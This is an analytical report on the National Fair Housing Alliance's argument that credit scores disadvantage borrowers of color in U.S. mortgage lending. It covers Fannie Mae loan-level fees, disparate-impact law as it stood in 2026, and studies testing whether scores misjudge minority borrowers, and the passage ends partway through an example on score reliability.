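# The National Fair Housing Alliance on Credit Scores and Racial Bias

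## How credit scores affect who gets a mortgage in the United States

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) is a civil rights organization in Washington, DC, that opposes discrimination in renting, home buying, mortgage lending and insurance. Founded in 1988, it is a national association of local fair housing groups. In 2013 it had more than 220 members, made up of nonprofit organizations, state and local civil rights agencies, and some individuals. That year Lisa Rice and Deidre Swesnik published a law review article, *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring on Communities of Color*. Rice was then NFHA's vice president and now leads it, and Swesnik ran its public policy and communications work. They argued that credit scores disadvantage people of color because the scores carry forward a long history of housing discrimination. NFHA has continued to make this argument, especially about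 mortgages, where a score helps determine whether a person can borrow and what the loan costs.

### From credit file to loan price

A buyer who puts 20 percent down on a $400,000 house needs a $320,000 loan. Years before the buyer applies, card issuers, car lenders and student loan servicers start telling the three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, how much the buyer owes and whether each payment arrived on time. Each bureau keeps these reports in a credit file, which is mostly a record of debts. Few landlords report rent, so the file usually doesn't show that a tenant has never missed a month.

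When the buyer applies, the mortgage lender orders the buyer's credit files and a credit score for each. The score comes from a model, a formula that statisticians fit to past borrowers' files to find patterns associated with falling seriously behind on a debt, usually by ninety days or more within two years. The older FICO models, known as Classic FICO, sort those patterns into five categories, and payment history counts most. The lender then determines one "representative" score for the whole loan, which Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* requires it to report.

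Credit scores rank borrowers by risk. Under the same model, someone at 720 is less likely to fall behind than someone at 660, but neither number is a probability. The share of borrowers at 660 who default rises in a recession and falls in a boom, and it differs between mortgages and credit cards. The same score also means different things under different models. Fannie Mae publishes separate fee schedules for Classic FICO and a newer model, VantageScore 4.0. The VantageScore schedule charges the same fees at scores 20 points higher throughout, so a VantageScore of 720 is priced like a Classic FICO score of 700.

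Mortgage lenders commonly sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies known as the Enterprises, which bundle the loans into securities and guarantee investors against default. Selling gives lenders money to make new loans. In practice, the Enterprises' purchase terms become the terms on which much of the country borrows. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approves the credit score models they may use. For about two decades, Classic FICO was the only one. Fannie Mae did not open VantageScore 4.0 to all its lenders until September 2026.

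A credit score first affects whether a borrower is approved. Fannie Mae runs most applications through underwriting software called Desktop Underwriter, and until November 2025 it also required a minimum score of 620 for those loans. It dropped that minimum, so the software can now accept a buyer with a score of 610 whose income, savings and payment record are strong. Lenders may still set their own minimums. For loans underwritten by a person, Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026) keeps both the minimum score and the requirement to use Classic FICO.

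### What a lower score costs

The score's effect on price is easier to measure, because the Enterprises publish their fees. A loan-level price adjustment (LLPA) is a one-time fee, set as a percentage of the loan, that an Enterprise charges the lender when it buys the mortgage. The lender passes it on to the borrower, either as a closing cost or as a higher interest rate for the life of the loan. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) sets the fee by credit score and by loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the home's value. The following selection from the schedule covers home-purchase loans longer than fifteen years.

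| Classic FICO | VantageScore 4.0 | Fee at 60.01–70% loan-to-value | Fee at 75.01–80% | Fee at 90.01–95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 or higher | 800 or higher | 0% | 0.375% | 0.250% |
| 740–759 | 760–779 | 0.125% | 0.875% | 0.625% |
| 700–719 | 720–739 | 0.375% | 1.375% | 1.125% |
| 660–679 | 680–699 | 0.750% | 1.875% | 1.625% |
| 639 or lower | 659 or lower | 1.500% | 2.750% | 2.250% |

Our buyer is borrowing 80 percent of the home's value. With a Classic FICO score of 670, the fee is 1.875 percent of $320,000, or $6,000. With a score of 780, it would be $1,200. The lower score adds $4,800 to the fee for the same house and down payment.

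Down payment matters nearly as much as score. A buyer who puts down 40 percent pays no fee with a score of 640 or above, and an eighth of a percent with a lower score, so family money can offset most of the added fee for poor credit. The fee also drops somewhat when the down payment is very small, because those buyers carry mortgage insurance, which covers part of the loss if they default. Refinancing to take out cash carries a much higher fee. The borrower at 670 would pay 4.75 percent at the same loan-to-value ratio. If no borrower on a loan has a score, Fannie Mae charges the fee for the lowest score band.

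Many borrowers with low scores never pay these fees. Fannie Mae waives them for first-time buyers who earn no more than their area's median income, or up to 120 percent of it where housing is expensive, and for several other groups, including buyers who use its HomeReady program. The fees also generally don't apply to loans backed by the Federal Housing Administration or the Department of Veterans Affairs, which have their own charges. The borrowers most exposed to the fees have middling scores and modest down payments, and either earn slightly too much for the waiver or have owned a home before.

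### How far scores differ by race

Credit files do not record race, so researchers must match them to another source or compare neighborhoods to measure racial gaps in scores. The most recent matched figures for individuals are from 2020, when the average VantageScore 4.0 was 719 for white Americans, 621 for Black Americans, 641 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 670 for Hispanic Americans and about 745 for Asian Americans. VantageScore (2025) put the average for all consumers at 701 in October 2025.

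The credit score gap between white and Black Americans is already 97 points at age 30 and is still 92 points at age 60. Differences in who has a credit file explain little of this gap, since about nine in ten people have one by age 30 and the rate barely varies by race.

Neighborhood figures show much the same pattern. Bankrate's *Does race affect credit score?* reports 2021 median scores from the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization, of 727 in white communities, 667 in Hispanic ones, 627 in Black ones and 612 in Native American ones. The institute defines a community as a zip code where more than 60 percent of residents belong to the group. The 2020 figures for individuals are the better guide, because the neighborhood medians leave out everyone who lives in a more mixed zip code and count the white residents of a mostly Black zip code in the Black figure.

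The median white credit score in 2020 was 743. On Fannie Mae's current VantageScore fee schedule, a buyer with that score who puts 20 percent down pays a fee of 1.25 percent. The median Black score was a little over 600, which falls in the lowest band, where the fee for the same down payment is 2.75 percent. These figures overstate what actual borrowers pay, because mortgage applicants tend to have higher scores than the general public and the income waivers exempt many of them from the fees. The gap still suggests how a fee schedule that doesn't mention race can lead to higher fees for one group than another.

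### Disparate impact

NFHA's legal case rests on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately and without adequate justification. Under this theory, NFHA does not need to show that anyone built a scoring model to disfavor Black or Hispanic borrowers. The theory comes from employment law, where the Supreme Court accepted it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote a three-step version for housing into its regulations in 2013.

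The person suing must first show that the rule causes a disparity. The lender may then defend the rule by proving that it serves a substantial and legitimate business interest. Even if the lender proves this, the person suing can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another rule or model that would serve the same interest with a smaller gap between groups.

The first step seems the easiest to prove for credit scores. Rice and Swesnik quote attorneys at K&L Gates, a firm that defends large banks, who conceded in 2011 that basic lending standards such as credit scores "impact" racial and ethnic groups differently. A court would still want proof that a particular lender's policy caused a particular disparity. Most of the argument is about the other two steps. At the second step, a lender will answer that scores predict who repays, which is a serious defense if it is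 true for every group. NFHA's interest in newer models and rent data is relevant to the third step, because the defense may not be enough if another model predicts repayment as well with a smaller racial or ethnic disparity.

### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

Mortgage lending falls under two federal laws, the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers all types of credit. When Rice and Swesnik wrote, the disparate impact theory seemed secure under both. All eleven federal appeals courts that had considered it under the Fair Housing Act had accepted it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for ECOA's regulations, had announced in 2012 that it would use the theory against lenders. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed in a Texas case known as *Inclusive Communities* that the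 Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." That September, HUD told its staff to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations.

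The largest change so far concerns the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of April 22 that took effect on July 21, states that the statute does not authorize disparate-impact liability. The old regulation had recognized an "effects test" since 1977, and its official commentary said that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged for their effects. The CFPB reasons that the Supreme Court has looked for statutory language about effects when allowing disparate-impact claims, that ECOA has no such language, and that the Court has never ruled on whether ECOA permits these claims. However, a 1976 Senate report told courts and agencies that they were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB quotes that passage but gives more weight to the statute's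 wording.

The Bureau expects lower compliance costs, though it had no data to estimate them. It also acknowledged that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it is the second suit against the rule.

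The Fair Housing Act matters more for mortgages than ECOA does, and disparate-impact claims survive under it. HUD (2026) proposed on January 14 to delete its three-step test for these claims and leave the matter to the courts. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. HUD objects that its regulations presumed discrimination whenever outcomes varied between groups. That is hard to reconcile with its own summary a page later, which says a practice with a discriminatory effect "may still be lawful" if the defendant can justify it. HUD's stronger argument draws on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision under which judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If HUD's regulations carry no special weight in court, repealing them changes less than it seems to. But under the same decision, the judge in the Massachusetts case will have to interpret ECOA without deferring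 to the CFPB.

Neither agency can overturn *Inclusive Communities*, so a borrower or a group such as NFHA can still bring a disparate-impact claim over a mortgage under the Fair Housing Act. A claim over a car loan or a credit card, which only ECOA covers, no longer has support in the federal regulations. Private plaintiffs will also have less help from the federal government. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

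Some states are moving the other way. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in both housing and lending. NFHA welcomed the guidance in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association, representing lenders, has asked a federal court to strike down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's central argument that a lender required to keep racial gaps small will end up considering race in its decisions, in violation of federal law.

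## NFHA's argument that scores measure the lender as well as the borrower

Rice and Swesnik answer the defense that credit scores predict who repays by arguing that a score also reflects the loans a person was able to get. They first presented the argument in June 2012, at a symposium on credit scoring sponsored by Suffolk University Law School and the National Consumer Law Center. At the time, regulators and banks were responding to the foreclosure crisis by proposing higher score requirements for the best mortgages. Rice and Swesnik thought regulators and banks were wrongly blaming borrowers. They believed that many borrowers had defaulted because of the terms of their loans, and that the defaults then lowered their scores and made the next loan harder to get.

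### How a divided market gets into a credit file

The argument begins with redlining. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that refinanced mortgages, drew maps that graded neighborhoods by risk and shaded the lowest grade red. In *Missing Credit*, testimony to a House committee, Rice (2019) describes a Los Angeles district that got the lowest grade largely because 2 percent of its residents were Black and some Mexican and Japanese families lived there. The Federal Housing Administration made it possible to buy a home with 10 percent down instead of the customary third, but it favored racially uniform neighborhoods. Rice reports that fewer than 2 percent of the mortgages the government backed between 1934 and 1962 went to people of color.

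Rice and Swesnik call the result a dual credit market. White borrowers could use regulated, cheaper lenders, while borrowers of color relied on finance companies, payday lenders and other costly sources. This division continued after laws prohibited it. In 2005 and 2006, about 54 percent of Black mortgage borrowers and 47 percent of Latino mortgage borrowers received subprime loans, compared with about 17 percent of white borrowers. Subprime loans are expensive and intended for people with weak credit.

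Differences in credit records could explain part of that gap, so the argument needs evidence that lenders steered people into worse loans than they qualified for. Some evidence comes from Countrywide, once the country's largest lender, which paid $335 million to settle a Justice Department case that included a steering charge. Rice and Swesnik also cite press reports that 41 percent of subprime loans in 2004, and as many as 61 percent in 2006, went to people who could have had a prime loan. If the analysts judged by scores alone, those percentages are too high, because a prime loan also requires documented income and an adequate down payment. Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015) found in *Credit Scoring and Loan Default* that subprime loans with thin documentation or small down payments increasingly went to people with higher scores.

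The dual market affects credit files because reporting to the bureaus is voluntary. A payday lender usually reports nothing when a customer repays, but if the customer defaults, a debt collector may report the unpaid loan. Someone who repays ten payday loans and defaults on the eleventh can end up with a file that shows only the default. Some creditors don't report because they want to save money, and others because they want to keep competitors from finding their best customers. Small nonprofit lenders may want to report good payments but be unable to. In an informal survey, NFHA found that some bureaus accepted only creditors with at least 500 or 1,000 files.

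Rice and Swesnik compare the borrower to a driver who takes a road test in a car with bad brakes and a failing transmission. The driver knocks over the cones and gets a low score, then repeats the course in a car that works properly and passes easily. The low score accurately recorded what happened on the course but was a poor measure of the driver's ability.

How well the analogy fits depends on what happens after the bad loan ends. If the borrower then gets an affordable mortgage, the old record may exaggerate the risk. But a foreclosure can also wipe out a family's savings, which makes the family more likely to miss payments on any loan. Rice's 2019 testimony lends some support to this second possibility. She described credit scores as largely a function of wealth, and said that households of color have less to fall back on and so must borrow more. If so, a low score could result from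 injustice and still predict risk accurately. Researchers have directly tested whether scores overstate the risk of lending to people of color.

Demyanyk, Koijen and Van Hemert (2010), in *Determinants and Consequences of Mortgage Default*, found that a borrower's score fell by 51 points on average when a mortgage payment became thirty days late. On Fannie Mae's current fee schedule, a drop of that size, from 715 to 664, would add $1,600 to the fee on a $320,000 loan with 20 percent down, or half a percent of the loan amount.

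### The five FICO categories

FICO keeps its formula secret but publishes the approximate weights of five categories of information. Rice and Swesnik object to all five.

| Category | Weight | Objection | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Costly loans cause missed payments that safer loans would not | A study of matched borrowers |
| Amounts owed | 30% | People without mainstream credit have less unused credit | Figures on who lacks a bank account |
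| Length of credit history | 15% | Years of unreported borrowing do not count | Inference from which lenders people use |
| New credit | 10% | People whom one lender rejects must apply to others | Denial rates by race |
| Types of credit used | 10% | Finance company loans may lower a score | A Federal Reserve consumer guide |

Payment history is the only category for which they have evidence that separates the effect of the loan from the effect of the borrower.

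The objection to amounts owed is plausible, but the sources Rice and Swesnik cite measure who has a bank account, not how much unused credit people have. The category depends partly on available credit, which puts someone without a credit card at a disadvantage. Rice and Swesnik cite a San Francisco Federal Reserve analysis for the claim that about half of Black and Latino people in the area it studied had no bank account. A national survey they cite elsewhere in the article found a much lower share, about 21 percent of Black households and 20 percent of Hispanic households.

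NFHA also infers that people who borrow from lenders that don't report to credit bureaus will have shorter credit histories. The 2020 figures show little racial difference in who has a credit file by age 30, but they don't show how old the accounts in those files are.

The objection to counting new credit has the least support. In 2010, lenders turned down Black mortgage applicants 2.5 times as often as white applicants, so Black borrowers may well have to apply to more lenders. However, FICO makes allowance for people who shop for one mortgage within a short period. Counting new credit would therefore mainly hurt applicants who wait for each rejection before applying again, and Rice and Swesnik say more research is needed on whether borrowers of color do this more often.

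Rice returned to the point in 2019 with a test in which NFHA sent pairs of shoppers to eight Virginia car dealerships. The nonwhite shopper in each pair had stronger finances but was offered costlier options 62.5 percent of the time, or at five of the eight dealerships. The test is evidence of unequal treatment, though from a small sample, and it doesn't show how many extra credit applications such treatment causes.

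On types of credit, the Federal Reserve's guide warned consumers that too many finance company accounts "might hurt your score." The warning is evidence that the penalty exists, but outsiders can't calculate its size without the formula.

Rice and Swesnik also object that scoring models rely on correlation. If people with gas-company credit cards default more often on mortgages, the cards are not the cause, and they compare such patterns to findings that drivers with certain star signs have more accidents. This is a weak criticism of prediction, because a lender only needs a pattern to hold among new borrowers, and repayment patterns are far more likely to hold than star-sign patterns. The objection is stronger as a point about fairness. If a pattern exists because lenders steered people into bad loans, using it to score borrowers would penalize those same people again.

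### Similar borrowers with different loans

The evidence on payment history comes from *Risky Borrowers or Risky Mortgages* by Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2011). Rice and Swesnik cite a 2010 version. The researchers compared subprime mortgages with loans from the Community Advantage Program, which offered traditional mortgages to lower-income and minority buyers. Comparing default rates alone would have proved little, because the program might have attracted safer borrowers.

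They dealt with this through propensity score matching. In this method, researchers first use borrowers' characteristics to estimate each one's probability of getting one kind of loan instead of the other. They then match borrowers who had similar probabilities but received different loans. If the characteristics include everything relevant, any remaining difference in defaults comes from the loan.

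Rice and Swesnik report that the matched subprime borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the program's borrowers. The study counted a loan as in default once it was ninety days late, according to UNC Alumni (2024). Ding and colleagues think it very likely that the program's loans did better because brokers did not originate them and they lacked risky features such as adjustable rates.

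An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for credit scores. If 4 of every 100 program borrowers default, compared with 16 of every 100 similar subprime borrowers, then about 12 of those 16 would have avoided default with the safer loan. But all 16 have a default in their credit files, and nothing in the files distinguishes those 12 from the other 4.

Matching can only balance characteristics the researchers observe. Two people with the same income and credit score may differ in job security or how much help they can get from relatives, which could affect both which loan they took and whether they repaid it. These differences would have to be very large to account for a gap of four or five to one, so the loans themselves probably explain much of it.

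*Foreclosing on the American Dream* (2011) provides related evidence from a larger group, though with fewer controls. It follows 46,000 low-income families who bought homes with traditional, carefully underwritten mortgages. Their median income was $30,000 and most put down less than 5 percent, yet their default rate was less than a quarter of the subprime rate. The comparison is with the subprime market as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loan, but it does show that low income and a small down payment were not enough to make a mortgage fail.

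Loan terms don't fully explain the defaults either. Researchers writing for New York University's Stern School of Business compared fixed-rate subprime loans of the same age from different years and found that these had also deteriorated, which adjustable rates can't explain. House prices probably explain part of the decline. As Bhardwaj and Sengupta point out, owners who can't keep up with payments can sell or refinance while prices are rising, but lose that option when prices stall. This undercuts the view that loan terms alone caused the crisis, but is less of a problem for the matched comparison because both groups of borrowers lived through the same national housing crash.

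Ding and colleagues compared loans rather than racial groups, so the racial part of NFHA's argument depends on the lending figures. If subprime loans cause extra missed payments, and Black borrowers received them about three times as often as white borrowers, then more of the resulting damage will be in Black borrowers' credit files.

### Did scores fail in the subprime crisis?

Rice and Swesnik go further and argue that existing scoring systems do not adequately predict risk. Their main support is Demyanyk's *Did Credit Scores Predict the Subprime Crisis?* (2008), a short article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Demyanyk grouped subprime mortgages by the year they began and the borrower's score, then looked at how many were seriously delinquent a year later. Between the 2005 and 2007 loans, the rate doubled for borrowers with scores of 500 to 600 and nearly quadrupled for those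 with scores above 700.

These increases sound damning, but they don't show that the scores stopped working. The following example uses invented starting rates and the same growth.

| Loans made in | Low scorers delinquent | High scorers delinquent | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10% | 2% | 5 to 1 | 8 points |
| 2007 | 20% | 8% | 2.5 to 1 | 12 points |

Low scorers were still the riskier group in 2007. Their risk relative to high scorers had halved since 2005, so by that measure the score separated borrowers less well. But the gap in percentage points had grown, so a lender that preferred high scorers would have avoided more bad loans per hundred in 2007 than in 2005.

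Demyanyk made the point about ranking explicitly two years later, in the Cleveland Fed's *Your Credit Score Is a Ranking, Not a Score* (2010). In the same data, borrowers with higher scores were delinquent much less often in every year. But the 2007 loans to borrowers with scores above 700 performed about as badly as the 2005 loans to borrowers with scores of 500 to 600.

That last detail makes it possible to estimate the real ratios. If the low scorers' rate on 2005 loans was *L*, the high scorers' rate on 2007 loans was also about *L*. The high scorers' rate had nearly quadrupled, so it must have been a little over *L*/4 on 2005 loans. The low scorers' rate had doubled to 2*L*. So low scorers were about four times as likely as high scorers to fall seriously behind on 2005 loans, but only about twice as likely on 2007 loans.

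This is a substantial loss in the scores' ability to distinguish borrowers who will default from those who won't, but it is far from making FICO scores "virtually meaningless," as a bank analyst quoted by Rice and Swesnik described them.

The rise in delinquency at every score level still matters to people with low scores, because lenders often respond to higher risk by raising their minimum score. The Cleveland Fed article gives an example from VantageScore. In 2003, a lender with a minimum score of 750 could expect 0.8 percent of its loans to default. From 2006 through 2008, it could expect 1.6 percent to default with the same minimum, and would have had to raise the minimum to 810 to return to the original risk. A borrower with a score of 780 would then no longer qualify, despite having done nothing differently. Rice and Swesnik objected to this kind of tightening.

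Bhardwaj and Sengupta examined the issue using data on more than seven million subprime mortgages from 2000 to 2006. They compared borrowers in neighboring score ranges whose loans began in the same period, and measured how much more likely the higher-scoring group was to avoid default. Among borrowers with low scores, that advantage shrank in later loans. The decline disappeared once they accounted for other features of the loans and for local unemployment and house prices. They concluded that FICO's ranking of borrowers had stayed fairly stable.

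In their explanation, lenders had begun to let a higher score make up for other risks, such as undocumented income or a small down payment, so a borrower with a better score was more likely to have a riskier loan. Rice and Swesnik describe much the same practice, complaining that lenders skipped basic checks for applicants with high scores. Their criticism of how lenders used scores holds up better than their claim that the scores could not predict risk.

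Two smaller pieces of Rice and Swesnik's evidence are also weaker than they look. They say that people with high scores had begun paying their credit cards before their mortgages, and take this as further proof that scores can't predict mortgage performance. According to National Mortgage News' *New Study Tests Traditional Thoughts on FICO Scores*, 0.3 percent of people with scores between 760 and 789 defaulted on a real estate loan in 2009, and 0.1 percent defaulted on a credit card. The order had changed, but hardly any of these people defaulted on either. Rice and Swesnik also cite Golden West Financial, which did not rely on FICO scores and had a default rate of 0.75 percent when the industry average for similar loans was 1.04 percent. One lender's results can't show whether its methods or its customers account for the lower rate.

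### Errors in credit reports

The article cites a 2004 study by the National Association of State Public Interest Research Groups, a consumer advocacy network, that found errors of some kind in 79 percent of credit reports. More than half of the reports had incorrect personal information, and 30 percent listed closed accounts as open. The group classed the errors in 25 percent of the reports as serious enough to cause a denial of credit.

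A Federal Trade Commission study from February 2013 produced much lower figures. Rice cited it in her 2019 testimony for the finding that one in four consumers identified errors that could affect their scores. The commission's headline finding was that five percent of consumers had errors that could lead to less favorable loan terms. That figure better indicates how often mistakes cost people money, and it still represents millions of people. The study came too late for the 2012 version of Rice and Swesnik's paper, but they could have included it in the published article.

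None of these figures shows that errors are more common in the files of people of color, but Rice's account of the dispute process suggests how they might be. When a consumer challenges an entry, the bureau asks the creditor to investigate and generally accepts its answer, so an abusive lender can confirm its own false report. If such lenders are concentrated in communities of color, uncorrected errors may be too, but Rice offers no data on this.

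### What Rice and Swesnik would change

The 2013 article ends with seven recommendations:

1. Collect payment data from more sources, including small lenders and community organizations.
2. Make errors easier to correct.
3. Disclose more about how scores work.
4. Test scoring systems for their effects on underserved groups, and adopt less discriminatory alternatives.
5. Stop using scores as a substitute for full underwriting.
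6. Evaluate the risk of loan products as well as borrowers.
7. Repair the credit records of people who suffered discrimination.

The seventh follows most directly from the idea that a credit file records the lender's conduct, and it has a precedent. In settlements in the early 2000s, fair housing groups sometimes persuaded banks to have a predatory loan deleted from the borrower's file. Later, some lenders would agree only to report the debt as satisfied, which left the late payments on the file.

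In her 2019 testimony, Rice moved from repairing individual files to changing what the bureaus accept. Besides calling for rent reporting, she proposed that bureaus "turn off" negative entries that might result from discrimination, fraud or abuse, and require creditors found liable for such conduct to correct their customers' records immediately. This was partly because many victims could not be found, even when settlements had called for corrections. A bureau that knew which loans were involved could suppress the entries without locating each borrower. The difficulty is deciding which entries qualify. A court judgment or settlement provides a clear test, but entries that only "might" result from misconduct could include many ordinary defaults.

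Rice also proposed that bureaus refuse negative information from any creditor that does not report positive information. This would help the payday borrower whose file shows one missed loan and none of the ten repaid ones. Creditors that wanted to keep using the threat of a bad credit report would have to start reporting on-time payments. Others might stop reporting altogether, and lenders would then lose some warnings about borrowers in trouble. Rice gave no estimate of how much either proposal would reduce the accuracy of scores.

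## Whether scores misjudge borrowers of color, and whether more data would help

FICO and the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus, defend scores as a race-blind measure of how people handle debt. Federal law bars scoring models from using race. Supporters say that within every racial group, people with higher scores default less often. They also point out that before scoring, a loan officer read each file and made a personal judgment, which was slow, varied from one officer to the next, and left more room for prejudice.

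Federal Reserve economists accepted most of this case. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which Congress had ordered in 2003, concluded that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get. But the economists found no compelling evidence that scoring had helped any racial group more than another. In survey data from 1983 to 2004, racial differences in the use of credit mostly changed little or widened.

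The evidence from mortgages is more favorable. *Tipping the SCALE* (Perry and Schnare 2021), which the National Association of Realtors funded, cites a 2002 study that found scores and automated underwriting allowed more borrowers to qualify, especially Black and Latino borrowers. Perry co-wrote that study, and both she and Schnare once worked for Freddie Mac, which had built scores into its underwriting software.

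### The Federal Reserve's test for racial proxies

For the 2007 report, the Board's staff obtained the anonymous TransUnion files of 301,536 people from June 2003 and matched them to Social Security records, which include race for most people. They checked the files again in December 2004 to see who had fallen at least ninety days behind on an account. They ranked everyone by credit score from 1 to 100, and the average rank was 54.8 for Asian Americans, 54.0 for white Americans, 38.2 for Hispanic Americans and 25.6 for Black Americans. The gap between white and Black Americans shrank by more than half once the staff accounted for age, sex, marital status and neighborhood characteristics such as income.

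A model with no access to race could still use a proxy for it. Suppose holding a certain store card has no bearing on repayment, but Black consumers hold it more often and also default more often for unrelated reasons. The card would help predict default in the whole population but not among white consumers alone. To look for such proxies, the economists built their own scoring model from 19 of the 312 items TransUnion supplied, then recalculated the weights using only white consumers. If any item had been standing in for race, it would have lost weight and Black consumers' scores would have changed, but those scores barely moved.

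*Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2012) extended the test by recalculating the weights and also rebuilding the model from scratch, choosing again from all 312 items while controlling for race. Recalculating the weights moved each racial group's average by less than 0.2 points out of 100, and rebuilding the model made little further difference. The method was able to detect a proxy, since it showed that the average age of a person's accounts partly stood in for the person's own age.

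One of Rice and Swesnik's objections to the FICO categories is that finance company loans may lower a score. The 2007 study also found that adding or removing items about these loans had little effect on the average score of any racial group.

Inside Mortgage Finance's *Credit Scores not Proxies for Loan Discrimination, Says Fed Report* (2007) overstated the Board's findings when it told lenders that the Board had found scores to be predictive and "not discriminatory." Avery and colleagues count an effect as a disparate impact only if it arises because an item stands in for race. Courts first ask a broader question, whether a neutral rule causes a disparity, and the average scores of white and Black consumers in this study were 28 points apart. The proxy test is more useful to a lender at the second step, as evidence that the items in a model predict repayment rather than merely standing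 in for race. But missed payments predict default among white borrowers too, so a model built entirely on white borrowers would still penalize a Black borrower whose missed payments resulted from a predatory loan.

The economists also checked whether scores exaggerate the risk of lending to Black borrowers. If they did, Black borrowers would repay more reliably than other borrowers with the same scores. The Federal Reserve Board found instead that Black borrowers fell seriously behind more often than their scores predicted, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants did so less often. To test whether worse loans were the reason, the economists looked at accounts opened in the second half of 2003 and adjusted for the amount borrowed, the estimated interest rate, and the types of loan and lender. These differences explained almost none of the result.

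This is the best evidence against the claim that scores make Black borrowers look riskier than they are, but it has some gaps. The economists had no data on individuals' wealth or employment history, and credit files rarely show whether a mortgage has an adjustable rate. The study also ended before the worst subprime loans were made.

### Equal treatment at each score, unequal approval

A score is calibrated if people with the same score default at the same rate, regardless of group. The Federal Reserve results suggest that scores slightly understated Black borrowers' risk of default. But even a perfectly calibrated score can lead to very different approval rates between groups. The table illustrates this with FICO scores from 2016, which Perry and Schnare take from Freddie Mac, and invented default rates that are the same for both groups at any given score.

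| FICO score | White adults | Black adults | Default rate in both groups (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 700 | 57.5% | 25.7% | 2% |
| 620–700 | 13.9% | 14.9% | 8% |
| Below 620 | 16.6% | 38.3% | 25% |
| No score | 12.0% | 21.2% | Unknown |

A lender that requires a score of 620 would accept about 71 percent of white adults and 41 percent of Black adults. NFHA could correctly say that this rule excludes Black adults at about twice the rate of white adults, even if FICO could also correctly say that a given score means the same thing for everyone.

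The table also shows how average default rates can mislead in discrimination cases. In a 2019 comment letter, a group with long experience in housing finance urged HUD to let disparate-impact cases consider default rates as well as lending criteria. In this example, 4.2 percent of the accepted Black borrowers would default, compared with 3.2 percent of the accepted white borrowers, even though the lender applied the same minimum score to everyone. The averages differ because a larger share of the accepted Black borrowers have scores close to the minimum.

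A score can be calibrated and still overstate some borrowers' risk if, as NFHA argues, bad loans cause defaults. Suppose two groups of borrowers all have a score of 640, and 16 of every 100 in each group default. The score is calibrated because the default rates match. But the first group has safe loans and unstable incomes, while the second has steadier incomes and costly loans. With safe loans, only 4 of every 100 in the second group would have defaulted, so a lender offering safe loans would overestimate their risk by a factor of four if it relied on the score. Checking scores against defaults can't reveal this, because it only measures how people did with the loans they received. Researchers have to compare similar borrowers with different loans, as Ding and colleagues did.

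The Federal Reserve's findings limit this argument. If bad loans had pushed Black borrowers' scores below what they deserved, those borrowers should have repaid more reliably than their scores predicted once they had loans like everyone else's. On average they did not, perhaps because low scores often reflect a lack of wealth, as Rice herself testified, and that makes any loan harder to repay.

### Less accurate scores for minority applicants

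Credit scores can be about right for a group on average and still predict poorly for individuals in it. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem in VantageScore 3.0, using TransUnion files on 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and put all minority groups in one category.

Rejected applicants never get the mortgage, so nobody can observe whether they would have repaid it. To include them, Blattner and Nelson looked instead at whether applicants fell ninety days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years.

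Their main measure of accuracy is, in effect, how often an applicant who later defaulted had a lower score than one who didn't. That would happen half the time with a useless score and every time with a perfect one. The rate was about five percentage points lower for minority applicants than for others.

Part of the reason is what their credit files contain. Scores ranked such pairs correctly about 72 percent of the time for people with one or two accounts, compared with 85 percent for people with ten to fourteen. They were also less accurate for people with a serious past default. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default. Differences in the number and age of accounts, past defaults and whether someone had a mortgage together explained 46 percent of the accuracy gap, so thin files alone explain less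 than that.

Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for minority applicants and gave their records more weight, but the gap hardly changed, even with machine-learning methods. They also tested adding records from payday lenders, a remedy that NFHA's account of the dual credit market might suggest, but this did not narrow the gap either. People who use payday loans are often already behind on their ordinary debts, so the extra records may add little. Much of the unexplained gap was among people with no past default. A first default may be harder to predict for people whose incomes are less stable.

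A simple example shows how an inaccurate score can hurt a good borrower. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender that knows a score is unreliable gives it less weight and relies more on the average for similar applicants:

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

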